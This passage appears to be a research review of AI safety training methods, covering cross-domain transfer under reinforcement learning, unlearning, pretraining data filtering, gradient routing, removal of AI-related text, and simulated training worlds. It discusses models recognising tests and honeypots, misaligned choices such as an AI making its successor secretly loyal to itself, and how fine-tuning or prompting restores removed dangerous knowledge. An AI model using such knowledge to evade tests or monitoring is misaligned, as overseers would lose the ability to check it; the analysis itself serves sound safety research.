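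The roadmap needs practice in conceptual physics to spill over into conceptual work on AI safety, but not into the skills that speed up AI development. It calls this work capabilities research and says that it could accelerate AI progress. It also describes a possible benefit, which is that a company that trains the missing skill directly may not have to raise general capability as far.

### Experiments on transfer between fields

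Researchers can measure spillover directly by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Most such experiments since 2025 have used reinforcement learning on small open models, and some have found strong transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.4% to 87.8%. Its scores also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming.

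The training method mattered as well as the subject. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, it still improved at mathematics and science, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Imitation produced a more specialised model, but the researchers had not chosen which abilities it would lose.

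Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found strong transfer in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after training on only 5,000 prompts. Mathematics training raised its score on short programming tasks from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems included almost no programming. Training on open-ended conversation did nearly as well, at 82.3%, and almost matched mathematics training on MATH500. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was much weaker. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the original model scored 4.3%, the one trained on mathematics 29.9%, and the one trained on conversation 61.2%.

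Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 existing models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and one programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it. The team then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on separate fields. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did help with mathematics and programming.

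The size of the effect depends greatly on the field tested. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time and tested it on all four. The "logic" problems all concern an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth.

| Field tested | Gain from training in that field (points) | Gain from training in another field (points) |
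|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 18.2 to 24.2 |
| Science | 27.3 | 9.0 to 18.5 |
| Logic | 76.6 | 3.6 to 12.8 |
| Puzzles | 26.7 | 2.3 to 3.8 |

Almost any training helped with mathematics, while logic and puzzles improved much only with training on those tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had found a similar division in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, programming and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output did not. They suggest that pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training can bring out skills the models already have in those fields, but the models have to learn less familiar skills from scratch.

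Some of the apparent transfer comes from learning how to present an answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's MATH500 score rose from 13% to 65% after training on a different mathematical task, but the starting score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the required form. The same problem affects the figures in the table. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored about 40% on MATH500 in Yang and colleagues' training runs and 71.6% in Yin and colleagues' tests. Its score on four-option science questions rose from about 10% to 19.6% after mathematics training. Guessing would give 25%, so the gain is poor evidence that the model got better at science.

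However, better formatting does not explain all of the transfer. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, and conversation training reduced them to 20.0%. Before either kind of training, only 1.8% of answers were correct but misformatted.

### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

The direction of transfer can also depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

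| Test | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Use of tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen got better at science and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. Gemma was already instruction-tuned and improved by only two points on MATH500, so it had less new skill to transfer. But even Qwen's gains in science and programming were much smaller than those Huan and colleagues got with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection.

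Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by supposing that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. In an idealised version, where training runs to its limit and the model carries out every suitable strategy perfectly, the chance of success on a new task becomes

P(success after) = P₀(favoured and suitable)/P₀(favoured).

P₀ gives the probabilities before training. "Favoured" strategies are those that training has encouraged for tasks like the new one, and "suitable" strategies are those that solve the new task.

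Suppose a model recalls a similar problem 50% of the time, works step by step 30% of the time and tries out possibilities 20% of the time. Mathematics training favours the last two, so recall disappears and working step by step rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The success rate then doubles on a programming task that only step-by-step work can solve, and falls from 50% to zero on a question that only recall can answer. The training causes both changes without teaching the model any new strategy.

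Qwen's behaviour partly fits this account. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. Mathematics training also raised its success rate per attempt on the problems of a 2024 mathematics contest from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 90% of them before training and 83% afterwards. The training mostly made existing skill more reliable, but on a planning task where Qwen had rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

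### What strong and weak transfer would mean

If training a system in a useful field also makes it much better in a dangerous one, developers can't keep it narrow by carefully choosing what to train it on. The experiments give some reason to expect this problem with programming, which AI research needs. Training in conversation and training in reasoning about law, finance and medicine both improved programming, so a developer who trained a policy adviser might also get a better programmer. The reverse would be less likely, since training in mathematics and code did little for law or medicine and improved conversation much less than direct practice did. Ordinary commercial training may therefore advance the ability Forethought wants to restrict more readily than the abilities it wants to encourage.

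Short programming tasks are very different from automated research, however, and skill at long tasks may transfer less. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training models on some kinds of single-step visual puzzle helped with many other kinds, but training on one game that takes many moves rarely helped with others and sometimes hurt. One explanation is that habits useful in one game can be harmful in another. If research skills transfer as poorly as skills at these games, a developer could build a good adviser without the long practice that would make it a good researcher. Nobody appears to have tested this in a leading model.

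Weak transfer would make this kind of selection easier but would also add work, because each ability would need its own problems, scoring method and checks for damage to other abilities. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) found that training only on search could weaken an agent's general reasoning and instruction following. To restore these abilities, the developers trained separate expert models in other fields and used them to teach the search agent. A developer of a narrow system could skip repairing abilities that the job did not need, but a system that advises on public policy needs general reasoning as much as a search agent does.

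The cost would be highest in the fields that Forethought most wants to promote, because a program cannot check their answers. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the largest gains in conversation came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Scoring only whether final answers were correct left conversation scores between 30% and 35%, even in another team's model trained on 46 times as many prompts. A developer of policy advisers might likewise have to pay for many human judgments, and the reward would then favour advice that people like, whether or not it is good.

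### Dangers of narrow systems

A narrow system can still do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, and that large-scale cyberattacks would not need general intelligence either. It also suggests that the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o may be an example of skilled emotional manipulation by a system far short of general intelligence. The article predicts that if abilities continue to develop unevenly, the first society-wide harm will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others.

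This weakens the case for narrow systems without defeating it. Narrowness mainly protects against a system that acts on its own, since escaping control takes many skills. It protects much less against a person who supplies the missing skills and uses the system as a weapon. Someone using a protein-design program, for example, can buy laboratory equipment and hide their plans, which the program cannot do itself. A moderately capable general AI agent with access to powerful specialised tools might also supply the missing skills, so the safety of a collection of services like Drexler's would depend on who or what could combine them.

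Forethought's proposal deals with part of this problem by restricting AI for engineered pathogens as well as AI for research. But its monopoly applies only above a high threshold of computation, and specialised systems can need much less. AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a leading language model. A dangerous biology model of similar size would fall outside the rule, so governments would need separate controls on its training data and on who can use it.

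## Keeping chosen abilities out during training

Pretraining teaches a broad language model about pathogens, so a developer can't keep it ignorant of them just by choosing its later training data. The developer has to remove the knowledge afterwards or stop the model from learning it during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use *capability shaping* to mean changing training so that a model lacks chosen abilities and keeps the rest. The *forget domain* is the material the model should be bad at, and the *retain domain* is the material it should stay good at.

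### Removing an ability after training

*Unlearning* methods work on a finished model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the best known, trains the model further to push its activations towards a random pattern on text from the forget domain and keep them close to their original values on other text. The model then does badly on questions about the forget domain and roughly as well as before on everything else.

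*Fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on a particular kind of text, usually undoes the effect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology, the model predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. Models that had never been trained on the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps.

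The knowledge can return even if nobody tries to restore it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to respond to dangerous text with activations unrelated to its original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon made this protection ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

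A likely reason is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place. If so, unlearning blocks access to an ability without removing it, and restoring access is much quicker than training the ability from scratch.

A low score straight after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that an ability is gone. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearning method RMU left a model much worse at predicting medical text than any of their pretraining methods did. But at the largest model size they tested, the RMU model recovered with a thirteenth of the fine-tuning that their most resistant model needed. This gap widened as the models grew.

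### Filtering documents

The obvious alternative is to delete the forget domain from the training text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Their main concern was open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract a list of characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific documents in the domain they wanted to keep out of training. A program then searched every document in the training collection for these terms. It kept documents containing fewer than two of them, which made up more than 91% of the total, and flagged the rest. A small classifier could then check whether the flagged documents belonged to the unwanted domain, but the strictest version skipped this check and removed them all. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered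 and unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Testing whether a model lacks such knowledge proved difficult, because a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where guessing should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test in which they showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test. On the multiple-choice questions they scored somewhat above chance, but still below the unfiltered model. They showed no clear loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

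O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000, so the computation required is a weak barrier. Good text may be harder to get, since the documents and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

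Anthropic tried something similar, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, and scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Filtering thus removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knew a lot about weapons.

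The Anthropic experiment also showed how hard it is to define a forget domain. A large language model with written instructions about what counted as harmful did best at classifying artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the filter stopped working, and the dangerous-knowledge score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

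A filter must also trade off missing relevant documents against flagging irrelevant ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the relevant documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are irrelevant.

### Filtering individual tokens

A model can learn a subject from brief passages in its training data. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents, but it picked up basic French because some of them contained a sentence or two of it. Deleting every document that contained French would also have removed a lot of good English.

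Rathi and Radford filter tokens instead. Their forget domain is medicine, which stands in for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to measure. Their retain domain includes biology, the subject that the filtering is most likely to damage by mistake.

The method needs a label for every token, which depends on context, since "virus" may refer to influenza or computers. Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many components with recognisable meanings. They found 600 components related to medicine in an existing model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to reproduce these labels and ran it on the whole training collection.

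During pretraining, the researchers tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model reads these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model can't read them either. This makes sentences less coherent but leaves the model less medical text to learn from.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a *compute slowdown*, *K*. If *L*_filtered(*C*) is a filtered model's loss on medical text after training with an amount of computation *C*, then *K* is the number for which

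*L*_filtered(*C*) = *L*_ordinary(*C*/*K*).

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removal gave a *K* of about 7,000, meaning that an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation would predict medical text equally well. Document filtering gave a *K* of about 30. Training text increased in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The model trained with removal was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering was about as good as an ordinary model with 330 million.

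The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend for ordinary models below 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest model in the series. The direction of the effect is better supported, because *K* rose steadily with model size for both kinds of filtering.

Results on question-answering tests were consistent with the loss measurements. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. When asked about symptoms and illnesses in everyday language, they often produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

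A model can learn to decline medical questions without having medical knowledge. After the same training in refusing, the model trained with removal declined such questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely declined others. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model only needs to notice unfamiliar material in order to refuse. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other.

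### Confining knowledge to parameters that developers can delete

Every filter misses some text, and the model learns from that text as usual. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, can limit the harm this does. The *gradient* is the set of small parameter changes that would improve a prediction. Gradient routing sends the changes from forget-domain text to a reserved part of the network, which developers delete after training.

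Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called *selective gradient masking*. In their Wikipedia experiment, the forget domain was biology, and they reserved a small share of the units in each layer. The treatment of an article depended on its label:

- If the label was biology, the model read the article with the whole network, but only the reserved parameters changed.
- If the label was a different subject, the reserved parameters were switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
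- If the article had no reliable label, training proceeded normally.

At the end they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Once the reserved parameters hold some biology, the network uses them heavily to predict biology text. So although unlabelled biology articles could in principle teach biology to the whole network, they change the reserved parameters most. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients each kind of text produced.

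The researchers tested how well the method copes with missing labels by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish ability. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which amounts to leakage of less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With simple filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

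In the Wikipedia experiment, which used a 254-million-parameter model, selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. It resisted fine-tuning for 350 steps, no longer than the strictest filter did, so its advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. It also produces two models from one training run. A developer could give the complete model to trusted researchers and release the one without the reserved parameters to everyone else.

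### Training against the forget domain

A filtered model never practises medicine, but it isn't trained to be bad at it either. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added such training. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and kept the most medical documents among those they had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on these documents in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

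ordinary: *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*_retain
suppression: *w* ← *w* + *κη*∇*L*_forget,

where *w* stands for the parameters, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, *η* is the usual step size and *κ* sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary step makes the retained text easier to predict, and a suppression step makes medical text harder to predict.

The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical articles it took for each model to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

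| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

RMU impaired medical answers the most, but fine-tuning reversed this almost as fast as it reversed the effect of filtering alone. DETER resisted fine-tuning about 20 times as long as filtering did, up from three times as long in the smallest models. Its advantage was smaller on medical questions, where DETER and token filtering were equally effective by the end of the fine-tuning.

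Success depended on whether ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages of recent gradients that training algorithms use to smooth their steps. In a small model, loss on biology text rose by 25.6 with shared averages, compared with 0.57 with separate ones. Seemingly identical methods can therefore have very different side effects.

Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on far more text, 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, which had not trained specifically on such articles. A filtered model might reach that level largely by learning the articles' style and vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested the model on particular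 facts, which probably take much more text to learn.

### Evidence against a single movable factor

These experiments contradict the claim that training can change only the general factor. Filtering lowered medical scores to near chance and left scores outside science unchanged. Ilić and Gignac had found that scores on medicine, law and other fields of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more across hundreds of ordinary models. The correlation was that high because nearly every developer had trained on both medicine and law, so it doesn't show that a model can't be good at one and bad at the other.

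Glarou and Jaggi's results also allow a rough estimate of *c*, the useful ability lost for each unit of unwanted ability removed in the threshold model. With DETER, loss rose by 0.59 on biology questions and by 4.09 on medical questions, a ratio of about 0.14. The same ratio for other subjects is about 0.04. If *c* is 0.14, a developer has to suppress the unwanted ability by only about 16% more than if suppression removed no useful ability. The same rise in loss may not reflect the same drop in ability, so these numbers show only that *c* is far from 1.

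How much useful ability a model loses depends on how close its work is to the forget domain. A model for drafting contracts can lose all of virology, but a model for designing vaccines needs much of the same virology as designing a pathogen does, and there *c* might be close to 1. In both medical studies, performance fell more in biology than in any other retained subject, although medicine and biology overlap much less than vaccine design and pathogen design do.

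### Abilities without a body of text

A classifier can find medical text because medicine has its own vocabulary, journals and textbooks. Planning has no such markers and, like reasoning about cause and effect, appears in nearly every kind of text, so a filter could not remove it and leave enough to train on. Selective gradient masking has the same problem, because it also needs someone to label examples of the forget domain. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a milder form of the problem even in medicine, since their classifier targets medical knowledge and may miss other text that improves medical ability.

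Filtering out examples of a bad disposition can make a model's behaviour worse. When other researchers removed insults and other toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without having learned any particular fact, and it may need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid.

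Someone can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search engine could find the same abstracts, which limits how much the model helps. This becomes less reassuring as models get better at combining hundreds of papers that no single reader has time to study.

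A model that has to learn a subject from documents in its prompt will at least have to reason about it at length. Rathi and Radford expect this to give monitoring systems more chances to notice what the model is doing. This protection depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning, and the most capable models increasingly don't need to.

The other large uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi all worked with models of fewer than two billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance*, at 6.9 billion, are far smaller than frontier models. The trends so far are encouraging, because token filtering, selective gradient masking and DETER all worked better in larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that filtering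 misses, or from a few more in a prompt. The labels may also get worse, because Rathi and Radford took theirs from models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data.

These studies also do not show what happens after the long reinforcement learning that leading models now receive. O'Brien and colleagues did not even include instruction tuning. Practice on thousands of tasks might unintentionally rebuild a missing skill, especially one such as programming that improves with training in many other fields.

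### Removing text about AI

Developers could use the same methods to keep a model from learning about itself. A crude filter would drop every machine learning paper and every website where people discuss AI safety, while a narrower one would drop only descriptions of how developers test and monitor models. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers on how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford mention text about monitoring chains of thought and about *honeypots*, fake opportunities to misbehave that developers use as tests. They expect their results to carry over to such text but did not test this.

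In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filter also covered stories about hostile machines, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. They then gave the model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the new AI loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals.

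Before further training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. After both models received the same training as assistants, they averaged 0.49 and 0.48 on seven ability benchmarks. The team trained only one model of each kind, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Removing 9% of the text therefore had little effect on general ability, at least in models of this size.

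However, the experiment measured a disposition rather than self-knowledge. The filter was designed to leave basic facts about AI in the training data, and the scenarios tested which action a model rates as likely for an AI assistant. They did not test whether the model could tell a test from real use, so a model could do better on the scenarios and still recognise tests as well as before.

Adding documents about good behavior reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues kept all the ordinary text and added made-up documents about AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, and misaligned choices fell to 9%. Adding them to filtered text gave about the same result. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model also learns a good deal about what such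 situations look like. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that knows little about its situation and one that has read about it and learned to behave well.

Others doubt that censorship can work at all. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superintelligence, argues that an AI smart enough to be dangerous could work out unaided that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. This is convincing for general truths like these, which follow from thinking about almost any goal, but less convincing for arbitrary facts. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which fictional company its developer uses in test emails, or how many safety tests it must pass before release.

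Later training and use would restore some of this information. A model has to learn that it is an AI assistant in order to act as one, and it may learn more from a customer's instructions or a web search. The filter would have to cover those sources too. A model meant to help with AI safety research would need the missing papers, so a developer could first train and test a version without them, and teach it the field only if it passed. The earlier tests would not cover any changes caused by that second round of training.

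### Censored simulations

A more radical proposal is to train AI in an invented world instead of on human text. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a 2022 essay, Jacob Cannell suggests raising AI agents inside simulations that contain no knowledge of modern technology. Information would flow out of the simulations but hardly ever in. People would judge the agents without the agents knowing it, and because the judgments would never be used as a training signal, the agents could not learn to please their judges. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts and compare their histories.

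The designers would have to control what the agents believe about the nature of their world. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, another version of the essay, explains that this gets harder as the simulated world's technology advances. Cannell therefore expects to start with historical or fantasy settings, and to design religions and philosophies that fit the agents' world without distorting their behaviour too much.

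An agent from a medieval fantasy world would be of no use to a hospital or a software company, so developers could use the simulation only to test a design. To make a useful product, they would have to train the same design on modern knowledge and hope that its character stayed the same. This is doubtful, because the new system would have the knowledge that the simulation had withheld, including the fact that people test AI systems. Training in the simulation would also have to produce strong general ability without the large amount of human writing that gives language models theirs.

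Clever agents might suspect the truth anyway. In 1641, long before computers existed, Descartes considered whether a demon was deceiving him about the entire external world. An agent with such a suspicion would know less about its judges than a language model does, but it might still behave better in case someone was watching.

### Conditions for each kind of plan

A training method has to meet four conditions to support one of the safety plans. Developers must be able to define the trait they want to keep out, and the model must keep most of its useful ability. The trait must stay out during further training, and the method must still work in much larger models.

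Building a system confined to useful fields is most feasible when the dangerous field is one like virology, because its text is recognisable and removing it does little harm to other abilities, unless the useful work is closely related. How hard the missing knowledge must be to restore depends on who can train the model further. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, it controls all later training, and the main concern is that prompts could supply the knowledge. If it releases the model openly, anyone can spend as much on fine-tuning as they like. The ability to automate AI research is harder to keep out than knowledge of virology. A filter can find papers on machine learning, but a researcher's skill at programming and running experiments comes from much more varied text and from practice.

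A large compute slowdown, *K*, does not meet the condition on scale by itself, because *K* has to grow as fast as training computation, *C*, to keep the unwanted ability constant. If *K* stays at 7,000 while developers use 100 times as much computation, the ordinary model that matches theirs in the forget domain will also be one trained with 100 times as much computation as before. Rathi and Radford found that *K* grows with scale, but nobody yet knows whether it would keep up with *C* between the scale of their models and the frontier.

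Developers who want a system to be unaware that it is being tested can define and remove facts about particular tests, but not the general skill of noticing that something looks staged. Filters for factual knowledge have so far worked better in larger models, but larger models also tend to be more capable, and a more capable model needs fewer clues to recognise a test.

Developers can't keep goals out of a system by deleting text, because the unwanted trait is a disposition. Scientist AI even has to be trained on text about people and machines pursuing goals so that it can predict what they will do. Consequence-invariant training instead leaves out rewards for results, which developers can define and control because they choose the rewards. The resulting system will probably be less skilled at long tasks. Whether it would stay free of goals under further training is largely untested. The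 researchers who retrained models to restore a missing ability used only fine-tuning on text, whereas the threat to a goal-free predictor is that someone will train it with rewards for results. Researchers could measure the danger by training predictors of several sizes this way and counting the steps before they start to pursue aims that nobody gave them.
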